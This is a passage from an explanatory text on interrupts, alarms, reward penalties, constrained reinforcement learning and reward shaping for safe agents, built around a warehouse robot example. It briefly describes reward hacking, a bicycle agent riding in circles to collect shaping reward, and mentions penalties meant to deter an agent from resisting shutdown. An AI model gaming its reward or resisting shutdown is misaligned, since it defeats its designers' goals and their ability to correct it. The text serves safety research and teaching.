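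### Alarms that direct planning

In *Alarms* (1995), Timothy Norman and Derek Long, computer scientists at University College London, used the word "alarm" for something more like an alarm clock. They wanted to control which goals an agent thinks about, and tested their mechanism on a simulated agent that manages a warehouse. The agent prepares orders, restocks and keeps itself charged. It often learns about a goal long before it needs to act on it, so it has to set the goal aside and come back to it at the right time.

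Each alarm pairs a goal with an intensity that changes over time. The intensity is zero until some starting time t₀, before which action would be pointless. It then rises in a straight line until the last moment at which the agent can start and still meet the deadline, t₁:

intensity at time t = i₀ + (i₁ − i₀) × (t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

where i₀ is the intensity at the start and i₁ the maximum, which reflects the importance of the goal.

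Suppose a customer is due to collect frozen food at 3:00, the order takes 15 minutes to prepare, and the food would spoil if the agent took it out before 2:00. Then t₀ is 2:00 and t₁ is 2:45. If the intensity rises from 2 to 8 and the threshold is 6, the alarm triggers at 2:30. With a threshold of 7, it triggers seven and a half minutes later. With a threshold of 9, it never triggers, and the customer gets no food unless the agent becomes less busy.

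Other events can also raise the alarm's intensity. If the customer arrives early, the agent treats this as a danger to the goal, and the intensity jumps immediately. An opportunity also raises the intensity, since a goal is worth considering sooner when the agent can achieve it easily. Some alarms recur automatically, such as one for restocking every Thursday, which saves the agent from thinking about restocking on other days.

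These alarms override much less than Sloman's do. A triggered alarm makes the agent consider a goal, but the agent returns to its existing plan unless it judges the new goal worth pursuing. In Norman's (1997) *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, an agent that adopts the goal deletes the alarm and leaves the rest to the planner, which may still decide to finish another job first. If the agent no longer wants the goal, it just deletes the alarm. Otherwise the intensity falls to a minimum and rises again, so the agent reconsiders the goal later.

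The threshold works rather like a thermostat. The agent sets a rate at which it has time to consider new goals, and this rate falls as its existing commitments take up more of its time. The threshold rises if alarms trigger faster than this rate and falls if they trigger more slowly. It also has a ceiling based on the importance of the actions in the current plan, with the most immediate actions counting most.

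Norman explained the ceiling with an old puzzle from artificial intelligence in which Nell is tied to a railway track and Dudley must save her. In Norman's version it is also lunchtime. If Dudley is busy rescuing Nell, the threshold is high and his hunger doesn't distract him. If he is busy eating when he notices her, the low importance of lunch keeps the ceiling low, so the alarm for Nell gets through. Without the ceiling, he might keep eating if he were busy enough.

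In Norman's simulation of a working day, the threshold reached 7.5 at eleven in the morning and fell to 2.5 at four the next morning. The alarm for tidying one of the rooms reached its maximum of 5 at two in the afternoon, but didn't trigger until eight in the evening, when the more important work was done. At night the agent had so little to do that it considered almost anything, which Norman compared to boredom.

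A six-hour delay does no harm if the goal is to tidy a room. But Norman recognised that the mechanism can also suppress a goal that the agent should consider at least briefly. The agent may be about to do something that will make a waiting goal impossible. This counts as a danger and raises the goal's alarm to its maximum, but if the threshold is higher still, the agent goes ahead and discovers the conflict only afterwards. An alarm meant to prevent harm would therefore need a maximum above any threshold the agent could reach, or a route that bypasses the threshold.

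### Avoiding costly switches

Interruptions take time even when they are justified. An animal that leaves a waterhole to look for food has to walk to the food and later back. If it switches too readily, it spends its time walking. Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010) call this *dithering*, and in *Flexible latching* they tested a simple way to reduce it in simulated animals that eat, drink, groom one another and explore.

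Eating and drinking have the highest priority, and the animals explore when nothing else needs attention. Each need except exploring has a store that runs down over time, and when the store falls below a trigger level, the animal sets out to refill it. Rohlfshagen and Bryson compared several rules for when to stop. An *unlatched* animal stops as soon as the store is back at the trigger level. A *strictly latched* animal continues to a higher level to build a reserve, and the gap between the two levels is the size of the latch.

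Strict latching can waste time when something interrupts the animal. If its grooming partner leaves when it needs only five more seconds of grooming, the animal may spend five minutes pursuing another partner to get those five seconds. A *flexibly latched* animal can treat the need as satisfied if the interruption comes after the store has passed an intermediate level. It then turns to whatever now has the highest priority. The trigger is an event that breaks off the current activity, such as a partner leaving or a food source running out, and it overrides the animal's commitment to filling the store completely. A computer that had saved its place would automatically return to the interrupted activity, but the animal resumes the activity only if it still deserves priority.

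Each trial ran for 5,000 time steps, and Rohlfshagen and Bryson counted how many steps an animal spent actually eating, drinking, grooming or exploring, as opposed to travelling. Without interruptions, unlatched animals managed 886 useful steps and never groomed or explored. With a latch of 100 units, they managed 3,498. The next experiment interrupted the animals one, three or five times during each activity:

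| Interruptions | Useful steps, strict latch | Useful steps, flexible latch | Exploring, strict latch | Exploring, flexible latch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,627 | 3,195 | 1,119 | 1,723 |
| 3 | 1,493 | 2,906 | 57 | 1,458 |
| 5 | 1,028 | 2,666 | 0 | 1,222 |

The figures for flexible latching come from animals that reconsidered their priorities at every interruption once the store was above the trigger level. Setting the intermediate level a little higher usually made no significant difference, so Rohlfshagen and Bryson recommended the simpler rule. In a less controlled world, where food sources ran out and reappeared elsewhere, flexible latching still produced 2,697 useful steps, compared with 2,131.

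They also made survival harder by having the animals start looking for food and water later. With two interruptions, their measure of deaths was 4,551 for strict latching and 861 for flexible latching. They then added something closer to an alarm by letting a critical need for food interrupt drinking, and vice versa. The measure fell from 861 to 417 with two interruptions and from 1,143 to 472 with three, although the statistical evidence for these changes was fairly weak. With one interruption, it rose from 0 to 60. The emergency interrupt therefore helped only when the animals were already being interrupted more than once.

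Even with flexible latching, an agent becomes less efficient as the number of interruptions grows. Some interruptions come from the agent's own competing needs, so Rohlfshagen and Bryson advise giving an agent only a few high-level motives that can interrupt one another. The same advice probably applies to alarms, since a warehouse robot with forty detectors, each able to stop it, might never reach the end of an aisle.

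### Is emotion a component or a by-product?

All these designs contain interrupts or thresholds that someone added deliberately. That doesn't settle whether they contain emotion, and researchers disagree about whether a designer has to build that in as well.

Sloman does not think that intelligence requires emotion. In his view, an intelligent agent needs alarms and filters, and emotional states can result when these disturb the agent's other activities. He complains that many readers took his paper with Croucher to mean that robots need emotions to be intelligent, when it argued only that intelligent robots would be capable of having them. The claim that intelligence requires emotion is trivially true if "emotion" covers every goal and preference, but if the word means one process disrupting another, emotion often gets in the way of sensible decisions.

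Sloman also rejects a well-known argument by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. Damage to the frontal lobes impairs both emotion and intelligence, and Damasio concluded that intelligence depends on emotion. Sloman replies that both may depend on some third mechanism, in which case damage to that mechanism could impair both even if intelligence doesn't depend on emotion.

Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), three researchers at IBM, disputed Sloman's position in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*. They proposed a dedicated mechanism to produce emotional states and use them to coordinate the rest of the system. It would regulate the agent's basic functioning, its responses to its surroundings, its attention and its thinking about itself, and it would help the agent learn by marking which experiences matter. They thought that a designer who left it out would have to anticipate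 every conflict between processes and specify a response to each.

Their mechanism relies mainly on *valence*, which is how good or bad something is for the agent's goals, and *arousal*, which is how stirred up the agent is. High arousal narrows attention and low arousal widens it, so a very important event can take over the agent's attention much as an alarm would. But the mechanism also operates outside emergencies. Alvarado and colleagues cite evidence that good moods help people learn and solve problems, which neither alarms nor conflicts over resources explain well.

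That evidence counts against treating all emotion as interruption, as did the example of music in Simon's footnote. It doesn't show that an artificial agent needs a single emotion mechanism, since a designer could provide learning and attention control separately. Alvarado and colleagues also read Sloman as holding that emotion, being a by-product, has no direct effect on behaviour, but this doesn't follow from his theory. A perturbance can affect behaviour even if no component exists to produce it, just as a traffic jam delays people although nobody designed it.

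The remaining disagreement is about how to divide a design into components, and it may not always have a definite answer. Alvarado and colleagues quote Sloman's admission that it is often unclear whether a capability needs its own component or emerges from the interaction of others. For keeping an agent from harm, this choice matters less than whether the interrupt works, since a robot doesn't need to be frightened to brake.

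A robot can appear frightened without having an interrupt. Alvarado and colleagues found that designers generally chose whichever theory of emotion suited their application. They tended to use theories of facial expression for sociable robots, and theories of reward and punishment, such as Rolls's, for robots that explored unfamiliar places. Sloman calls a model *shallow* if it simply links conditions to displays, perhaps through a variable labelled "angry". He wrote one for teaching, with simulated robots that could be glum, surprised, neutral or happy, and saw nothing wrong with such programs as long as nobody mistook them for explanations of emotion.

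An observer can't tell which kind of design an agent has by watching it, because infinitely many architectures could produce the same lifetime of behaviour, as Sloman points out. A warehouse manager who sees a robot stop for a hundred people in a row still doesn't know whether an alarm stopped it or stopping had the highest value each time.

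## How does a reward penalty steer an agent?

An agent receives a reward penalty when harm occurs, which is usually too late to prevent it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car so close to a pedestrian that it will hit them even if it brakes at once. They call such a state *irrecoverable*. The penalty therefore has to change what the agent does in earlier states, when it can still avoid the collision.

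### How a penalty spreads backwards

The value of an action depends on where it leads. If the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, then

value of an action = reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)

This is the Bellman equation. A Q-learning agent applies it after every move, using the right-hand side to correct its estimate of the left.

Suppose the points robot drives down an aisle towards a person and passes through three states, *far*, *near* and *close*. At *close* it is moving too fast to stop, so its next move is a collision, which brings −100 and ends the run. At *near* it can turn into a side aisle instead, and it already has the correct estimate of 20 points for this detour. Every other move brings −1, and γ is 0.9. The robot has never hit anyone, so its initial estimate for driving on is 50 points in all three states. To keep the arithmetic short, each new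 estimate replaces the old one.

| | Driving on from *far* | Driving on from *near* | Driving on from *close* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After the first run | 44 | 44 | −100 |
| After the second run | 38.6 | −91 | −100 |
| After the third run | 17 | −91 | −100 |

The first run ends in a collision, which sets the value of driving on at *close* to −100. But the robot had already updated its estimate for driving on at *near*, when *close* still had a high value. That estimate is 44, which is still higher than the value of the detour, so the robot drives on again in the second run. When it reaches *close*, the estimate for *near* becomes −1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −91, and the robot then hits the person again. On the third run it takes the detour through the side aisle.

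The penalty has almost no effect on *far*, because the best action at *near* is now the detour, worth 20, so driving on from *far* is worth −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. If there were no side aisle, the penalty would spread one state further back after another collision, and driving on from *far* would be worth about −83. In practice, learners adjust each estimate only part of the way at each update, so they need more collisions, though many also replay stored experiences, which reduces the number needed.

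Thomas and Luo's group also calculated how large a penalty must be for every safe action to be worth more than every unsafe one. In their calculation, the agent receives the penalty C on every step after a violation, forever. If a violation follows at most H steps after the agent enters an irrecoverable state, then it is enough that

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, C must exceed about 1.9 if H is 10, and about 7.2 if H is 20. A longer delay requires a larger penalty because the agent discounts the harm more and collects more reward before it happens. The result assumes a world without chance, in which each action is either safe or unsafe.

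### A penalty is a price

Most real decisions involve chance. Suppose an agent can either stop and gain nothing, or go on and gain g, but with probability p of causing harm. If the penalty for the harm is P, going on is worth g − pP on average. The agent therefore stops only if P is greater than g/p.

If the points robot gains one point (g = 1) from an action with a 1% chance of hitting somebody (p = 0.01), the break-even penalty is g/p = 100 points.

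| Gain from going on | Penalty | Average result of going on | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Goes on |
| 1 | 200 | 1 − 2 = −1 | Stops |
| 3 | 200 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Goes on |

If the penalty is 50 points for each person hit, a robot that faces this choice a thousand times gains 1,000 points, hits about ten people and loses 500 points. It still has a net gain of 500 points, so it has no reason to change.

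The last row of the table is more worrying because the designers had found a penalty that worked, but it no longer stopped the robot once a rush order tripled the gain from going on. A penalty can also fail if the robot underestimates the risk. If the robot estimates p at 0.004 when it is really 0.01, its break-even penalty is 250, so it goes on despite a penalty of 200. The same arithmetic applies to a penalty for resisting shutdown.

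*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises against treating broken rules as a penalty because, if reward has no upper limit, a large enough reward may make breaking a rule worthwhile. Its agent estimates reward and violations separately, and compares rewards only among the actions with the lowest estimated violations. This gives avoiding violations strict priority over reward, which may or may not be equivalent to a very large penalty.

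Designers can't solve the problem by making every penalty enormous, because an agent can avoid most penalties by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the *inaction trap*. In its experiments, agents trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for finishing the task, saw their success rate fall to zero in every run. *ROSARL* (2023) proposes having the agent estimate a sufficient penalty as it learns. In one of its tests, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal and uses its current estimate as the reward whenever it falls into lava.

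### Extra rewards that cannot forbid anything

Designers also add rewards and penalties as hints. A robot that earns points only for deliveries may wander for a long time before making one, so its designers might also give it points for getting closer to the shelf. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent rode in circles to collect the extra reward instead of going to the goal.

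Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe from this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. They also proved that any other extra reward for moving between states, except one that only rescales the whole reward, may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

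The first half of the theorem holds because the agent gains each potential when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves. Suppose the designers want to discourage the robot from using a busy aisle, so they give the aisle a potential of −100 and everywhere else a potential of zero. The robot receives 0.9 × (−100) − 0 = −90 when it enters the aisle. If it leaves on its next move, it receives 0.9 × 0 − (−100) = 100, which is worth 90 when discounted by one step, so the two rewards cancel. If it stays longer, it receives 10 points for each extra move, and the discounted total is still zero.

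Over a whole path, all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. Bahrpeyma explains this in terms of values: shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in state s, so the order of the actions doesn't change.

Shaping of this kind can therefore speed up learning, but it can't forbid anything the original reward favours. If the busy aisle was the robot's best route before shaping, it will still be the best route afterwards. To forbid the aisle, the designers have to add a penalty that the robot does not get back, which changes the task.

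Designers who use potential-based shaping can add an ordinary penalty by accident if the task has an end. The shaping rewards then cancel only if the final state has the same potential however the agent reaches it, and designers usually set that potential to zero. If a collision ends the run and the designers give it a potential of −100, the robot never leaves that state and so never gets back the points it lost by entering. The theorem that shaping preserves the best policy does not cover this penalty.

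Another proof helps explain why shaping acts as a hint. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the extra rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potentials as its first value estimates. The two make the same updates throughout. They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values, for example by usually taking the highest-valued action and occasionally a random one. The busy-aisle potential therefore has the same effect as giving the robot a low starting estimate of the aisle's value. This might prevent some accidents early on, but a robot that keeps exploring will eventually correct the estimate.

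A misleading hint doesn't change the best policy, but the agent may take much longer to find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from useful states.

### Letting an algorithm set the price

Designers often find it easier to say how much harm they will tolerate than to decide how large the penalty for it should be. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, they record harm as a *cost*, separate from the reward, for example one unit for each moment the robot spends in a danger zone. They set a limit d on the expected cost of an *episode*, meaning one complete run of the task. The agent has to find the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the limit.

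The usual method turns the limit back into a penalty. The agent maximises

expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the penalty for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm changes λ to

λ + η × (measured cost − d)

where η is a small step size, and it sets λ to zero if the result is negative. If the limit is 25, η is 0.01 and an average episode costs 45, λ rises by 0.2. If the cost then falls to 15, λ falls by 0.1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

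The penalty λ may never settle. Suppose the points robot is limited to one collision for every thousand times it faces the choice in the table above. While λ is below 100, the robot always goes on and causes about ten collisions per thousand choices, so λ rises. Once λ passes 100, the robot always stops and causes none, so λ falls. The best policy within the limit is to go on one time in ten, but λ keeps swinging around 100, and the robot alternates between always going on and always stopping.

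Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that such swings cause violations during training. To reduce them, they used a *PID controller*, a tool from engineering that also responds to the current size of the excess and how fast the cost is changing. It can raise the penalty weight while the cost is still climbing, without waiting for the excess to accumulate.

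Sometimes no penalty is large enough to prevent every violation. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained controllers to keep a building at a comfortable temperature, with a limit of zero violations. But an episode could begin with the building already too hot or too cold, so every policy had some violations. The penalty multiplier rose to its maximum of 100 in all ten runs, but violations remained.

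### Safe on average

The limit applies to the average cost, so an agent that meets it can still do serious harm in a particular episode. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25, but in one episode in ten the cost is four times the limit. The multiplier responds only to the average, so it adjusts the same way for this policy as for one whose cost is 10 in every episode.

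Five standard algorithms were tested on three tasks in which a simulated robot moves among hazards. The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also broke the limit on average, so their bad episodes are not surprising. The clearest contrast between average and worst episodes came from an algorithm called CPO, which on one task had an average cost of 19 but a cost of 139 in its worst tenth. It also barely performed the task, with a return of 2.9 when other algorithms managed about 25.

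Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter methods, including some that penalise the worst episodes directly. On the task with many hazards, the return fell towards zero, and the worst tenth of episodes still had a cost of about 130 or more. On tasks where a simulated animal or robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, several methods made even the worst episodes safe and kept the return high. They suggest that a penalty works when the agent can reliably find episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A runner can slow down a little, but a robot surrounded by hazards may have no route that is both safe and rewarding.

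### How much the size of the penalty matters

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight tasks with 25 fixed multipliers, from 0.1 to 10. The best multiplier depended on both the task and the limit, and repeated runs with the same multiplier often differed widely. On one task, they chose a multiplier to suit a limit of 25, but the average cost was 4.75. Adjusting the multiplier automatically did not consistently work better. On a task of moving between goals, none of the three methods they compared stayed within a limit of 25, though two exceeded it by less than one unit.

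This is partly because a penalty has to be large relative to the rewards it competes with, just as the break-even penalty g/p rises with g. Tetteh and Fleming used multipliers of about 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation, where rewards were in the tens, and 20 to 30 for running, where they were in the thousands. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. The largest that preserved at least three quarters of the return was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two more.

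The same difficulty arises in training language models. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes training a therapy chatbot on a reward for clinical skill minus a penalty for unsafe replies. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 without the penalty and 0.13 with a penalty weight of 0.1. Weights of 0.2 and 1.0 often made the total reward negative early in training and destabilised the learning.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, provide the best evidence for automatic adjustment. They trained simulated robots on eight tasks at three difficulty levels and counted a policy as safe if its average cost stayed below 25.

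| Difficulty | Safe tasks, no penalty | Safe tasks, cost subtracted from reward | Safe tasks, adjusted multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Level 2 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Level 3 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Three methods, two of which adjust a multiplier, also stayed close to the limit under most of the settings that Tomilin and colleagues tried. This conflicts with Spoor's results less than it may seem to, since changing the settings of an algorithm that adjusts the multiplier is different from changing the multiplier itself. The safety of the method in the last column also came with rather low rewards.

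An agent that is safe at the end of training may have been unsafe earlier. Tomilin and colleagues followed four methods through training on a task where a humanoid robot had to obey a speed limit. All four finished within the limit, but three had exceeded it earlier, and one averaged more than double the limit over the whole of training. In two navigation tasks, every method had noticeable violations because the agents first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe.

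### Harms the agent has never met

The points robot hit two people before it learned to use the side aisle. Learning from harm in this way is tolerable if the harm is frequent and mild. If the harm is rare, the agent may never encounter it in training. Suppose a certain manoeuvre causes an accident once in 10,000 attempts, and the robot tries it 1,000 times in training. The chance that it never has an accident is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. About nine in ten such robots would in effect estimate p at zero, so no penalty, however large, would deter them.

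*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) similarly criticized constrained reinforcement learning because the field's methods were designed for costs that the agent meets often, not for violations caused by rare events. Ordinary testing has the same weakness, because a thousand trial runs would probably miss a rare accident.

Agents that use neural networks may also forget the penalty. A simple learner that stores its values in a table keeps the −100 for as long as it avoids that state, but a network's estimates continue to change as it trains, often on recent experience. Once an agent has learned to avoid collisions, it soon has no recent ones to train on. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) found that a standard network-based learner kept returning to catastrophes for as long as it trained, even in very simple problems.

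Its remedy was to train a second network, the *fear model*, to predict how likely a catastrophe is within a certain number of steps, and to use this prediction as a penalty. In the simple problems, agents with a fear model learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely. In the video game Asteroids, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe, they lost fewer lives and scored higher. The fear model resembles an alarm, since it is a separate detector that gives early warning of danger. But it changes the agent's values and cannot interrupt its actions, so a large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty.

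If the harm is unacceptable even once, the agent needs information about it beforehand. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) assumes that designers can't foresee every catastrophic action. The agent records each one after it happens and never repeats that action in that state. Other agents can use the same record, so a fleet of a hundred robots might have only one accident of each kind. The method doesn't prevent that first accident, and the record is of little use to a single robot that the accident destroys.

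The agent can instead predict the harm. Thomas and colleagues had their agent learn a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, look up to ten steps ahead and apply the penalty to predicted violations. The designers specified which states counted as violations, such as a walking robot falling over, and the agent learned which actions led to them. It had fewer violations than several methods without a model and earned comparable rewards. But it built the model from its own experience, beginning with random actions, so it could still fall before it learned to predict falls. Errors in a model also grow with each step it looks ahead, so distant harms are harder to predict.

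Designers can start training the agent in a simulation, where its early accidents hurt nobody. The penalty then applies only to dangers that the simulation includes, and it may leave out, for example, a child on a scooter.

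## Can an interrupt be rewritten as a reward?

If stopping has the highest value whenever a person steps in front of the points robot, the robot will stop without a separate brake. Someone could therefore argue that an interrupt is only a consequence of maximising reward. On this view, an agent with the right rewards would stop what it was doing whenever it ought to, and designers would only have to improve the rewards to get better interruptions.

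### Stopping when something else is better

The best support for this argument is a theorem in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). The paper extends reinforcement learning beyond single moves to long activities, such as travelling to another city. It defines an *option* as a course of action with three parts: a set of states in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a stopping condition that gives the probability of ending it in each state. An option for opening a door, for example, can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends once the door is open. A response routine is also an option. The braking robot's routine starts when a person is close, keeps the wheels locked, and stops when the person has gone.

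An agent normally picks the option with the highest value and follows it until its stopping condition is met. Sutton and colleagues considered an agent that checks at every step whether to continue. Suppose the points robot is driving to a shelf, and the rest of the trip is worth 30 points. A person steps out, and the value of continuing drops to 10. Turning into a side aisle is worth 20, so the robot should abandon the first option and take the second.

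The *interruption theorem* generalises this. If an agent ends an option whenever continuing has a lower value than choosing again, its new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state. It is strictly better from any state where the agent has some chance of interrupting an option this way.

The proof compares two agents that behave identically until choosing a new option first has a higher value than continuing the current one. The first agent continues its option, while the second drops it and chooses again, and from then on both follow the original policy. The second agent has a higher expected return from that point, so it does at least as well overall. The same reasoning applies to every later option.

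Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the theorem on a task of reaching a goal as quickly as possible by way of seven landmarks, where each option led straight to one landmark. The agent took 600 steps when it had to complete every option, but 474 when it could interrupt an option and turn toward the next landmark before reaching the current one. This was close to the 425 steps of the best possible route. In another task, the agent had to move a weight along a line, and one of its options brought the weight to a complete halt halfway. Allowing interruptions reduced the time from over 200 steps to 121.

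On this view, braking for a person is the same kind of decision as cutting a corner. Comparing values could also make the robot stop in cases nobody built a detector for, such as when a customer cancels the order. The theorem doesn't guarantee safety, though, because driving on may still have the highest value if the collision penalty is too small.

### What the comparison costs

The theorem takes the values as given. In the landmark task, a planner had already done most of the computation by working out the value of every option, so checking the values at each step took little more. Sutton and colleagues call the result a "nearly free improvement", but that is true only because the planner had computed the values in advance.

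A warehouse robot can't always prepare in this way. Simon proposed the interrupt for a mind that does only a few things at once and has to meet deadlines. Such a mind can't keep re-evaluating everything it might do. Suppose the robot is moving at two metres per second, needs one metre to stop, and sees a person three metres ahead, so it has one second to decide. If it needs a second and a half to work out the values of its options from the camera images, it will reach the right answer too late. A crude detector that responds in a tenth of a second would stop it with 1.8 metres to spare.

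The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as an action with a value. An agent should keep thinking only if it expects the improvement in its choice to be worth more than the time lost. If a pause loses the robot two points but has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a route worth 30 points more, the robot gains 3 − 2 = 1 point on average by pausing, so it should pause. If the robot keeps rolling towards a person while it thinks, thinking for the same time could lose it a hundred points, so it should act immediately.

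Jean Harb and colleagues later applied a similar idea to options by penalizing a learning agent for switching between them. The agent then abandons an option only if the alternative is better by more than the penalty, which makes it less likely to switch back and forth.

Deciding whether to think also takes time, however. At some point the agent needs a quick rule, such as an alarm, that it can apply without evaluating the rule each time. A trained neural network could estimate values quickly enough to replace the alarm, but the network would then be very close to what Sloman calls an alarm.

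A defender of the reward view could reply that the designers can do the calculation beforehand, penalising false alarms and missed people and installing whichever detector gives the highest return overall. This is probably the right way to decide whether a brake is worth having. But the calculation explains why the designers install a brake, and the robot they build still has one.

### Can a penalty have absolute priority?

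Some designers want safety to take strict priority over deliveries. Under *lexicographic priority*, no gain on a lower goal can outweigh any loss on a higher one. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same. Aran Nayebi's design for agents that accept shutdown ranks its goals this way.

A large enough penalty can sometimes produce the same choices. Compare the safest policy available with a riskier one that adds at least δ to the probability of harm. Suppose the riskier policy earns at most G more points from the task, and the penalty P counts in full whenever the harm occurs. The riskier policy then gains at most G and loses at least Pδ, so the agent chooses the safest policy if

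Pδ > G, or equivalently P > G/δ

If G is 100 and δ is 0.001, the penalty must exceed 100,000. When several policies are equally safe, the penalty reduces the total reward of each by the same amount, so the agent picks the one with the highest task return, as an agent with lexicographic priority would.

*ROSARL* arrives at a similar formula for tasks that end in either a safe state or an unsafe one. Its penalty is

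(r_max − r_min) × D / C

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards, and D is the longest time that the task can take on average. C is roughly the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of a safe ending. With rewards between −1 and 1, D at 50 moves and C at 0.001, the formula again gives 100,000. In an example with only four states, C is 1 − 2p, where p measures how random the effects of the agent's actions are, up to a half. As p rises from 0.4 to 0.49, C falls from 0.2 to 0.02, which by itself multiplies the penalty by ten. As p approaches a half, the penalty grows without limit.

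The problem is easier if nothing happens by chance, because a policy is then either certain to lead to failure or certain not to. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that in this case some finite penalty is always enough to make the best policy avoid failure wherever it can. Any larger penalty also works, although designers usually can't calculate the minimum.

The argument can fail when the agent can take arbitrarily small extra risks, because δ then has no lower limit. Suppose the robot can drive faster than walking pace and gains ten points for each extra metre per second. Driving x metres per second faster adds 0.0001 × x² to the probability of a collision. The robot's expected score from the extra speed is therefore 10x − P × 0.0001 × x², which is highest when x = 50,000/P.

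| Penalty | Extra speed the robot chooses | Added chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 metres per second | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 metres per second | 1 in 4 million |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005 metres per second | 1 in 400 million |

The robot always drives slightly faster than walking pace, however large the penalty. It would stay at walking pace if the added risk were 0.0001 × x instead, because any penalty above 100,000 would then outweigh the reward for extra speed. A finite penalty therefore works only if the agent's gain per unit of added risk is bounded. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates the difference with a route past a danger zone. An agent given a penalty takes a shorter path that clips the edge of the zone, while one given lexicographic priority goes all the way round.

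But going all the way round isn't always sensible. If leaving the charging station adds even a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting somebody, a robot that gives safety strict priority will never leave. An agent that learns its risk estimates has a similar problem. Two estimates are almost never exactly equal, so the lower-priority goal almost never affects its choice. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier method that avoids this by allowing each goal some slack. They concede that goals which permit no trade-off may be uncommon in practice. For very small risks, the penalty's compromise is probably closer to what most designers want.

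### What very large penalties do to learning

A penalty of 100,000 may be correct in theory but hard to learn from. Suppose an action causes an accident once in 10,000 attempts, so that the penalty lowers its average value by ten points. After 10,000 attempts, the robot will typically have had zero, one or two accidents, so it will estimate the loss at 0, 10 or 20 points. If two routes differ by five points in delivery time, the robot still can't tell which is better.

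Learners that adjust their estimates by a fixed fraction react even more strongly. If the robot moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, one accident lowers the estimate by about 10,000 points. The robot would then need 88 uneventful attempts to bring the estimate back to within a point of its previous value, and it is unlikely to make them because its estimate for the action is now so low.

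*ROSARL* measured this trade-off in its lava grid, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. The agent took longer to learn with larger penalties, but learned unsafe policies when the penalty was too small. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can also cause poor exploration and numerical problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, but this is hard to apply when nobody can calculate that penalty.

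### What a single reward can't express

The G/δ argument concerns only which policy is best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Suppose the penalty for harm is 100,000 points and the robot is choosing between two flawed policies. One has a 0.1% chance of causing harm and earns nothing. The other has a 0.10005% chance and earns 90 points. The added risk lowers the expected reward by only 0.05 points, so the robot prefers the second policy, whereas under lexicographic priority it would prefer the first.

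Skalse and Abate studied *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They proved that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy the best one. But no such reward can rank all policies lexicographically, meaning by one goal first and by the next only to break ties, except in trivial cases such as two goals that always agree. A single reward can combine several goals only by adding them up with fixed weights.

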